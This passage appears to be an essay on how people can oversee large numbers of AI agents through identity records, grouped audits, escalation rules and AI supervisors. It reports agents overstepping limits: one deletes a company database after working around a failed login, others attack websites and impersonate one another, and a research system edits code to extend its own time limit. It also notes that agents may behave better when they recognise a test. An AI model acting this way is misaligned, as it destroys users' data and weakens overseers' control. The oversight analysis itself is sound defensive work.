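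These figures can also be read as showing that students with one voice were better at telling good agents from bad ones than students with four. The other three rooms worked perfectly throughout, so students should have trusted them more as the evidence accumulated. Students with one voice did, and ended up trusting the good rooms 44 points more than the bad one. For students with four voices, the gap was only 18 points.

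Component-specific trust isn't necessarily accurate, since someone could judge four agents separately and be wrong about all of them. The experiment also doesn't show that separate voices stop distrust from spreading, because trust in the good rooms rose among the students who heard only one voice.

Lopez and colleagues add that their task was easy and had no time limit, and that students could do everything by hand. An overseer with fifty agents is less free to do the work by hand, and would also have to remember fifty voices.

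### Who people think they are dealing with

Robots let researchers separate body from identity, which always go together in people. One program can control several bodies, giving each its own name and voice or having them all speak as one character. Two characters can also share a body. Researchers use these arrangements to study what people infer from names and voices, and what exactly people trust.

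In *You Had Me at Hello*, Bejarano, Reig and colleagues (2022) showed 166 people short animations of three robots introducing themselves at a help desk. The 42 versions differed in the robots' names and voices, which robots spoke, and whether they said "I" or "we". Participants then described who was there and how the robots were related.

When each robot had its own name and voice, participants treated the robots as separate individuals in 46% of the relationships they described and as a single being in 2%. When the robots shared a name and voice, the figures were 8% and 27%. Participants also rated the robots as less unified when they had separate names and voices (54 out of 100) than when they shared them (80). The animations contained no information about the robots' software, so participants inferred how many minds there were largely from how the robots introduced themselves.

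In *A Gender-Controlled Replication Study on Deconstructed Trustee Theory*, Bejarano and Williams asked what people trust when a robot's character can be separated from its body. Deconstructed trustee theory is the idea that people can trust the body and the character to different degrees. In an online study, 189 people watched a video of a purple robot and a yellow robot at work. The purple robot flew off and either discovered an air leak or caused one. The yellow robot then told the viewers the news, either in its own voice or in the purple robot's voice.

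When the purple robot caused the leak, viewers lost more trust in its character than in its body. They also lost trust in the yellow body, which had only delivered the bad news. Bejarano and Williams call this a tendency to "shoot the messenger". Trust in both the yellow body and its usual character fell especially sharply when the purple robot's voice came out of the yellow body.

The study repeated an earlier experiment with new names and confirmed only some of its results. Viewers had to rate bodies and characters separately, which may have encouraged a distinction they would not otherwise have made.

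AI agents have no bodies, but overseers receive bad news about one agent from another. If a monitoring agent reports that a coding agent has deleted the wrong file, an overseer who reacted like these viewers would trust the monitor less, even though it did its job. A company that sends every report through one assistant could make that assistant seem unreliable whenever anything goes wrong.

### Ping and Pong

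In *Meet My Sidekick!*, Moore, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave one robot two characters to test whether people would blame only the character responsible for a mistake. The robot had a camera for a head and a gripper on an arm. Twelve students met a single character called Ping. Another twelve met Ping and Pong, who shared control of the whole robot. For the last twelve, Ping controlled the head and base, while Pong controlled the arm and spoke from a speaker on its wrist.

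In a sorting task, the robot failed to pick up one block and dropped another off the table. Eight of the twelve students blamed Pong alone when it controlled the arm, and eight of twelve blamed both Ping and Pong when they shared control. In another task, the robot swept all the blocks off the table, including the student's. Seven of twelve blamed Pong when it controlled the arm, compared with three of twelve when control was shared, but in this task the overall difference in blame could have been due to chance.

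The arrangement of characters had no detectable effect on how much students trusted the robot or how competent they thought it was. Four of the 24 students who met both characters seem to have confused them, and several asked which voice belonged to which name. When the researchers swapped those four students' answers, ratings of Pong's reliability fell after the mistakes, while Ping's hardly changed. Moore and colleagues rightly treat this result as preliminary, because they decided on the swap after seeing the answers.

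Separate names can therefore sometimes help people direct blame at a particular agent, but people had trouble telling even two names apart when they sounded alike. An overseer with fifty named agents would have far more chances to remember a failure correctly but attach it to the wrong name.

### What belongs in an agent's record

A name or colour helps an overseer tell agents apart. To predict what an agent will do, the overseer also needs a record of its past behaviour, which software can keep only if the agent has a stable identifier.

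Several systems announced in 2025 provide identifiers for agents. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, an agent publishes a card that lists its name, version and skills. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents identities in a company's directory, so administrators can control what each one can access. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, lets clients leave feedback about an agent under a lasting identifier.

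These systems help people find agents and control their access, but they are less useful for predicting how agents will behave. An Agent2Agent card need not include the model the agent runs on, and a client's feedback covers only the failures that the client noticed. An agent's identifier should come from the software that runs the agent, because agents can get their own names wrong. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents impersonated another by mistake.

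For predicting behaviour, a record needs at least the following entries. The example is invented.

| Entry | Example | What the overseer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 4.1, since 3 March | Find other agents that may share a fault, and see when older evidence stopped applying |
| Instructions | Twelfth revision | Check whether a problem began with a change of wording |
| Permissions | May edit and delete customer records | Judge how much damage a mistake could do |
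| Tasks done | 400 done, 60 of them checked; 9 of the checked tasks involved a failed login | Calculate failure rates, and see which situations nobody has checked |
| Failures found | 3, all after a failed login | Learn when the agent goes wrong |

This agent failed 3 of its 60 checked tasks, or 5%. All three failures were among the nine tasks with a failed login, so its failure rate on those tasks was 33%. An overseer who saw only the 5% would spread checks across all the agent's work, but one who saw the full record could concentrate on tasks with failed logins. Nine tasks are too few for a precise rate, so the software should also show how similar agents have behaved after failed logins.

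### Many names for one model, one name for many models

The main danger of giving agents memorable characters is that the characters may not match the underlying software. Different personas on one model make the agents seem independent when they aren't. Bejarano and colleagues' experiment shows how readily people infer separate minds from separate names and voices.

Suppose two reviewers called Ada and Boris each miss 20% of defects. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same defect 4% of the time. If they run on one model, their errors might have a correlation of 0.68, the figure for forecasting agents that shared a model. They would then both miss it

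20% × 20% + 0.68 × 20% × 80% = 14.9%

of the time, which is nearly four times as often. An overseer who took Ada and Boris for separate minds would have far too much confidence in their agreement.

Some designers see advantages in this kind of illusion. Jackson, Bejarano and colleagues, in *Design, Performance, and Perception of Robot Identity*, imagine a group of robots controlled by one program, where one robot has to do something people will dislike. It could attribute the action to a "scapegoat identity" so that people keep liking the rest. Moore and colleagues similarly suggest giving the jobs most likely to fail to a smaller, specialised persona, so that users keep trusting the system as a whole.

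That may suit a company selling home robots, and it is fair if the persona corresponds to a separate part that is less reliable. But if the same model runs every persona, the scapegoat is blamed for a fault they all share, and an overseer who retired it would not fix the fault. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that people might lose trust if they discovered the illusion. They cite a small study in which people trusted a robot less after it misled them about which object it would pick up, even though the rules of the game allowed this.

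Keeping an agent's name when its model changes causes the opposite mistake. Suppose Ada has passed 500 checks without a failure, and similar agents fail 2% of their tasks on average. With a k of 50, the pooling formula puts Ada's failure rate at 1 ÷ 550, or about 0.2%. If the vendor then replaces the model with one whose behaviour is unrelated to the old one's, the best estimate returns to 2%, about eleven times as high, but the overseer still sees the same name and record.

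A lasting identifier does not prevent this mistake. Under ERC-8004, for example, an owner can change an agent's description without changing its identifier. Discarding an agent's record after every small update would waste evidence, so the software should keep it and label it with the version that produced it. The overseer can give the old record more weight if the old and new versions behave alike on the same tests. A new name can also hide a bad record if the vendor relaunches a failing agent on the same model.

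### Choosing cues that carry information

Colours and voices would be most useful if each combination of model version and instructions had its own. Three reviewers that share both should look like copies of one reviewer, and the screen should show that their approvals come from the same source. When a vendor changes the model, something visible should change too, such as a version number beside the name.

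Agents can be named after their tasks, because a name's main use is to help the overseer find the agent in the log. Labels such as "refunds" and "tests" are harder to mix up than "Ping" and "Pong", and they don't suggest a personality that someone might mistake for the agent's actual disposition.

An agent's permissions need their own mark, because any agent with PocketOS's access token could have deleted the database. No fixed set of colours can show both an agent's model and its permissions well, so the overseer should be able to regroup the agents after a failure by whatever might have caused the failure.

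None of the experiments described here tested looks or voices that matched real differences in software, so it is uncertain how much such cues would help. The experiments also involved no more than four agents at once. The fighter pilots show that experienced people can sometimes tell that many apart without special help, but no aid has been shown to let someone tell fifty apart. The most promising aid is a detailed on-screen record. It leaves the argument's conclusion largely unchanged, because an overseer who consults the record does not have to rely on a personal impression of each agent.

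## Dividing oversight by groups, samples and supervisors

Even if a company keeps a good record for each of 200 agents, nobody may have time to read them all. According to Foster, people oversee ordinary software through commands, but overseeing agents is largely a matter of allocating attention. A company can allocate attention in several ways without anyone having to know every agent. Each misses some kinds of failure, so most companies will need more than one.

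### Grouping agents by possible cause

After a failure, an overseer can list its possible causes and look up the other agents that share each one. These groups can be very different, as the PocketOS case shows. According to Aquino, the agent that deleted the database belonged to Cursor, a coding tool, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

| Possible cause | Agents to check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
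| The model tends to work around failed logins | All agents on Claude Opus 4.6, whatever their job | Test them on failed logins and restrict them until the results are in |
| Cursor's instructions or software encourage this | All Cursor agents, whatever their model | Change the settings or the tool |
| The access token was in a readable file | All agents that can read the file, from any vendor | Move the token |

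An overseer who can sort the agents by model, instructions and permissions can draw up these three lists in minutes, but sorting the agents by persona would not produce any of them.

The same labels can guide routine checks, but using too many makes the groups too small. Three models, five sets of instructions and four sets of permissions allow 60 combinations, so 200 agents would average about three per group. Partial pooling can help a little by using evidence from similar groups. A simpler solution is to define the standing groups only by model and instructions, which shape how an agent tends to act, and to keep a separate list of agents with dangerous permissions. This gives 15 groups averaging about 13 agents each.

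Grouping agents fails when the labels don't include the real cause of a problem. For example, a vendor may update a model without announcing it, or several agents may pick up the same bad advice from a shared document. Passi and Singh recommend that companies adopt an agent system only if the vendor grants access to the logs of any incident and allows independent assessment. A company could also make notice of model changes a condition of adoption.

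### Random audits

Grouping helps an overseer decide where to look after a failure, but somebody has to find the first failure. One way is to check a random sample.

Suppose 2 of 200 agents misbehave and an overseer picks 20 agents at random. The chance of missing both bad ones is

(180 ÷ 200) × (179 ÷ 199) = 81%

so the sample includes at least one of them only 19% of the time. For an even chance, the overseer would have to pick 59 agents, and for a 95% chance, 155.

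Even if the sample includes a bad agent, the overseer may not see it misbehave. If it misbehaves in 5% of its actions, the chance that 30 randomly chosen actions include at least one bad one is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%

Checking 30 actions from each of 20 agents takes 600 checks and gives the overseer only about a 15% chance of seeing any bad action by either bad agent. Spreading the 600 checks across all 200 agents, with three actions from each, raises the chance to 26%. Both samples contain 0.3 bad actions on average, but they are more bunched together in the 20-agent sample, where the overseer usually finds none and occasionally finds several from one agent.

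The broad audit reveals little about any particular agent. If the other 198 agents make ordinary mistakes in 1% of their actions, the audit will find about six of them, and one failure in three actions doesn't show whether an agent is bad or just made an ordinary mistake. A sensible compromise is to sample broadly and then check 30 more actions from each agent that failed, which takes 180 more checks for six agents.

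The trade-off between breadth and depth disappears when all the agents in a group share a fault. If faulty instructions make each of 40 agents misbehave in 5% of its actions, a random sample of 30 actions has a 79% chance of revealing the fault, whether the actions come from one agent or from thirty. Random audits are therefore much better at finding a bad group than at finding a single bad agent.

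These figures assume that a check always reveals a bad action. In the study of silent defects, participants caught only 28 of 71. At that rate, the 79% falls to about 45%. The figures also assume that software chooses the sample at random and that the agents can't tell which actions someone will check. Even if every check were perfect, sampling would be poor protection against rare disasters. If an agent does something disastrous once in 1,000 actions, 30 checks have a 3% chance of including it, and the check would come after the damage.

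Checks that take less effort let an overseer cover more work. One task in the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied was to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs, which should move in alternation when a fly walks. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But this check can miss errors. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that mixed them up could attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looked plausible.

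Overseers can also test agents in ways that managers can't test people, because agents can be rolled back, replayed and copied (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026, *The New Science of Managing Agents*). An overseer could copy an agent at the moment its login fails and run the copy several times in a sealed environment. If the agent looks for another password half the time, five replays have a 97% chance of showing this at least once, so the overseer doesn't have to wait weeks for enough real failed logins. Replays require a realistic environment and access to the same model, which METR lacked after OpenAI withdrew the main model in the July 2026 incident. The agent may also behave better if it recognises the test.

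### Escalation to a person

An escalation rule sends a case to a person when a specified event occurs. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) suggest in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that fixed checkpoints suit stable work, while uncertain work calls for human intervention as problems arise. They also want stricter control of irreversible actions, so sending an email or deleting a database would require more authority than drafting the email or flagging a database entry.

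The simplest arrangement relies on agents to ask for help. Groth had one agent per project coordinate the others, and each conversation's title had a coloured mark. Green meant that work was ready for a decision, yellow that the agent needed information, and red that it was stuck. Groth later dropped the marks. They would not have helped PocketOS, because its agent wasn't stuck; it had found a way to continue.

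Tomašev and colleagues give two reasons why an agent may not speak up when it should. Models are inclined to follow instructions and please, so an agent may not challenge a request from a person or a more capable agent. It may also carry out any request that doesn't break an explicit safety rule, even one that makes little sense in context. They propose training agents to stop and question such requests. Such training would be useful, but in July 2026 no more than six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried. Software outside the agent should therefore raise the most serious cases.

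The agent must also be unable to change the rule. Passi and Singh describe a 2024 system from Sakana AI that was meant to automate scientific research. When its experiments exceeded their time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

A rule that covers too much will flag more cases than the overseer can review carefully. Suppose 200 agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A rule that flags nine of those ten and 1% of the harmless actions will produce about 109 cases. At six minutes each, they would take almost eleven hours to review, and only one in twelve would be harmful. A tired overseer would soon approve them without reading them. If the rule applies only to irreversible actions, and there are 500 of those a day, it will raise about five false alarms. Audits then have to catch the harmful actions that can be undone.

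The person who receives a case also needs the power to act on it. Passi and Singh want companies to specify who may stop an agent, revoke its access, order it to repeat the work, or contest a result before anyone relies on it. Otherwise the overseer mainly serves to take the blame. This is one reason they think the companies that build agents and those that use them share responsibility for oversight. An overseer can't revoke a permission if the builder provided no way to do it, or if the company using the agent hasn't given them the authority.

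### Sharing agents among several overseers

When there are too many agents for one person to oversee, the obvious response is to hire more overseers. Managers have long faced the same problem with people, and they call the number of people who report to one manager the span of control.

According to Gallup figures in Harter's *Span of Control*, managers in the United States had an average of 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 a year earlier. A few very large teams raise that average. The median is five or six, and only 13% of managers have 25 or more.

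Gallup finds no single best team size. It depends partly on how much work managers do besides managing. Nearly all of them do some, and it typically takes about 40% of their time. Among those who spend more than that, engagement (roughly, commitment to one's job) falls as their teams grow. An engineer who writes code while overseeing agents should probably have fewer agents than someone who only oversees.

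Gallup measured engagement, not how accurately managers could predict their employees' behaviour, so we can't infer from its figures how many agents one person can know. Employees also bring problems to their manager, which a faulty agent may not do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* considers human management structures a reasonable starting point, but warns that they rest on human constraints that agents may not share. For example, Harter recommends a weekly conversation of 15 to 30 minutes with each employee, but agents don't need encouragement, and talking to 67 of them for that long would take an overseer between 17 and 34 hours a week.

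Companies also have to decide whether to give each overseer a separate job. Patel and Pinciroli (2019), in *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, tested this with 28 students, who worked in pairs to direct eight real robots building a simple structure. In one condition, the students had fixed roles. One told the robots where to carry each object, and the other steered individual robots to put it precisely in place. In the other, both students could do everything and divided the work as they liked.

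With fixed roles, the student in charge of carrying had less to do in all 14 pairs and was easily distracted. With free roles, the pairs worked in parallel, and whoever finished first often helped the other. The median completion time was 7.9 minutes with free roles and 10.6 with fixed ones, but with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance. The students' preference was clearer, with 25 of 28 favouring free roles. Free roles also came with a wider choice of controls, which may be what some of them preferred.

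None of the robots misbehaved, so the experiment doesn't show which arrangement is better for finding bad agents. A good reason to specialise when looking for them is that someone who sees all of one model's failures can learn how it tends to fail, while three people who each see a third of the failures may all dismiss them as bad luck. But with complete specialisation, nobody else can take over when an overseer is away or notice what that overseer misses.

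Partial overlap solves some of this. It also lets a company estimate how much its overseers miss. Suppose two overseers separately check the same batch of work. One finds 12 failures and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second overseer has found half of the first one's failures, which suggests that the second finds about half of all failures and that there are about

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

in the batch. Together they have found 16, so they have probably missed about four. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low if some failures are hard for everyone to see, as silent defects probably are.

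Overseers with overlapping duties also need a rule for disagreements. In Patel and Pinciroli's app, if both students gave orders to the same robot, the most recent order took precedence. The same rule would be dangerous for oversight, because one overseer could restart an agent that another had just stopped. An order to stop should remain in force until the person who gave it, or someone senior, withdraws it.

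### AI supervisors

An AI supervisor can read every log, including the thousands of actions that a random sample leaves out. The human overseer then has to know a few supervisors instead of 200 agents, though the supervisors have dispositions too.

*Trust Between AI Agents* measured some of them in a game. Four agents each held one part of a password, and the team escaped if one submitted the full password correctly. An agent could pay a coin to check a teammate's part. The game eliminated any agent that submitted a wrong password, or a random agent if no agent submitted a password. Three agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that could make it fail at chosen times.

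When the scripted teammate was always right, four of the six models learned to check far less. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 4.9 checks per game without memory of earlier games and 1.3 with it. Checking less saves money, but it would be risky in a supervisor, because an agent could behave well for weeks before its first serious failure. Software should therefore set a minimum number of random checks that the supervisor cannot reduce.

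The models also differed in which teammates they checked after the scripted teammate failed in the first game. GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its later checks at that teammate, up from 7% when it had no memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28%, up from 3%. Two Claude models kept spreading their checks across the team. Opus made 2.1 checks per game, up from 1.3 when nobody failed, and more than half of the extra checks went to teammates that had never failed. The result is less clear for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which made 2.2 checks per game either way.

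This tendency depended on the pattern of failures. After two failures in a row at the start, both Claude models aimed more than half of their checks at the teammate responsible. When the same two failures were further apart, Opus aimed 37% of its checks at that teammate and Sonnet aimed 24%. A company choosing a supervisor should therefore test it with several patterns of failure.

Constant suspicion did not work well either. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly reduced its checking even when its teammate was always right, and 99% of its deaths came from nobody submitting a password. However, the game penalizes delay, while in real work a supervisor may be right to delay an action such as deleting a database. The study also used simple arithmetic puzzles and only ten runs for each pattern of failure, so it is better evidence that models differ than of how any of them would supervise real work.

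A more basic problem arises when a supervisor runs on the same model as the agents it supervises. As Lattimer and colleagues note, agents that share a model also share many of their errors. Suppose an agent and its supervisor would each misjudge 10% of cases. If their errors were independent, the supervisor would catch 90% of the agent's errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.68, the figure for forecasting agents that shared a model, both are wrong in

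10% × 10% + 0.68 × 10% × 90% = 7.1%

of cases, so the supervisor catches only 29% of the errors. With a different model and a correlation of 0.40, it catches 54%. Changing the model helps, but the supervisor still misses almost half.

Supervisors do better when they can run a test instead of giving an opinion, because whether a test fails doesn't depend on which model reads the result. Lattimer and colleagues add that agents tend to agree with what they are told, even when it is wrong, so a supervisor should examine the work before it reads the agent's explanation.

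Several supervisors may also influence one another. In the mathematics experiments by Lattimer and colleagues, agents that worked together tended to settle on one idea too early. A system that had them explore alternatives and had a team check each promising answer solved 78% of 23 hard problems, compared with 57% for an ordinary team of four and 35% for agents working alone. In other experiments, ten agents did better as one group on some tasks and as separate teams on others, with differences of up to 13 percentage points. These experiments measured problem-solving, not the detection of bad behaviour, but they suggest that each supervisor should record a verdict before seeing the others'.

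A company can measure how much a supervisor misses by planting known faults in the work. If the supervisor finds 17 of 20, it probably catches between 62% and 97% of faults of that kind. It may do worse on faults that nobody thought to plant, so a human should still check a random sample of the work it has approved. These checks also help the human keep up their knowledge of how the agents fail.

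### Limiting the number of agents

Davenport would avoid most of these complications by keeping the number of agents small. Davenport argues that agents behave well only if people watch them, that people can follow perhaps fewer than ten, and that even a group of people can't keep track of more. Davenport also argues that larger numbers bring more potential for mischief, citing attacks by OpenAI's agents on several websites besides Hugging Face, and concludes that governments should outlaw large swarms. Davenport doesn't accept having agents monitor one another as a substitute, since nobody has yet shown how to make it work.

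In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) is more impressed by what swarms can do. Mollick used to think that people would have to organise agents much as they would a company, but the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem needed very little of this. OpenAI set the goals, divided the agents into a few groups and changed their direction once, and the agents did most of the coordination themselves.

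This shows that thousands of agents can work without detailed human management, but not that they can do so safely. Mollick acknowledges that the agents in the Hugging Face attack organised themselves in a similar way. A person who checked 600 of the 2.7 million messages in the Navier–Stokes project would have seen about one in 4,500.

A better reply to Davenport is that an overseer needs to know each kind of agent, not each agent. An overseer who can make 400 six-minute checks in a 40-hour week and wants 30 checks per agent can cover 13 agents, which is close to Davenport's figure. But if the agents in a group share a model and instructions, the same 400 checks can cover 13 groups, whether they contain 13 agents or 200. Davenport's worry still applies to a single agent that differs from the rest of its group.

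A legal limit on the number of agents would also be hard to apply. OpenAI's Codex started three agents when Mollick asked it for article ideas, and thirteen when he described three teams in a few sentences. A user could break a limit of ten without meaning to. A limit also would not have protected PocketOS, which lost its database to a single agent.

Davenport's case is strongest for large groups of agents that can communicate freely. The agents in the July 2026 incident became much more dangerous once they found a way to exchange messages. Until monitoring improves, it would be reasonable to limit how many agents can communicate with one another, and to run a few agents with any new combination of model and instructions before running hundreds.

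### Two hundred agents and three overseers

Suppose a company has 200 agents and three overseers, Ruth, Omar and Lena. It sorts the agents by model version and instructions into 12 groups of at most 30, and each overseer is responsible for four groups. Twenty of the agents can delete records, make payments or write to customers, and software holds any unusual action of this kind until a person approves it.

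Each overseer spends half of a 40-hour week on planned checks. At six minutes per check, the three of them can make 600 a week.

| Use of the checks | Number per week |
|---|---|
| 30 actions from each of the 12 groups, including at least one from every agent | 360 |
| 30 more actions from each of up to six agents that failed | 180 |
| Second readings of another overseer's cases | 60 |

The other half of the week is for held actions, replays, repairs and whatever goes wrong. Some of that time should stay free so that urgent cases don't have to wait.

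An AI supervisor that runs on a different model from the agents reads all the logs. It can send extra cases to the overseers, but cannot remove any from the random sample. Each month, the company plants faults to see how many the supervisor and the overseers find.

If a fault makes a whole group misbehave in 5% of its actions, the sample has a 79% chance of including a bad action in any week. If the overseers miss as much as the participants in the study of silent defects did, they have a 45% chance of noticing a bad action in a week and a 91% chance over four weeks. They are much less likely to find two bad agents in otherwise sound groups. Each week, the sample has about a 17% chance of including a bad action by either agent, and the overseers have about a 7% chance of noticing one. For such agents, the company depends mainly on tight permissions, held actions and the AI supervisor.

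Ruth has to know how each of her four groups of agents tends to behave in the situations that matter, such as a failed login, a missing file or an ambiguous request, but she does not have to remember individual agents' names or personalities. With five such situations, that makes 20 facts, which she can check on her screen if she forgets. She must also know when a model or its instructions last changed, and understand the work well enough to notice when an agent has reached a correct answer by a bad method.

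Omar and Lena need to know the same things about their own groups. All three must know which agents can do irreversible damage, how to stop any of the 200, and which kinds of fault the AI supervisor tends to miss. Each also reads 20 of a colleague's cases every week, so when Ruth is away, Omar already has some idea of how her groups behave.
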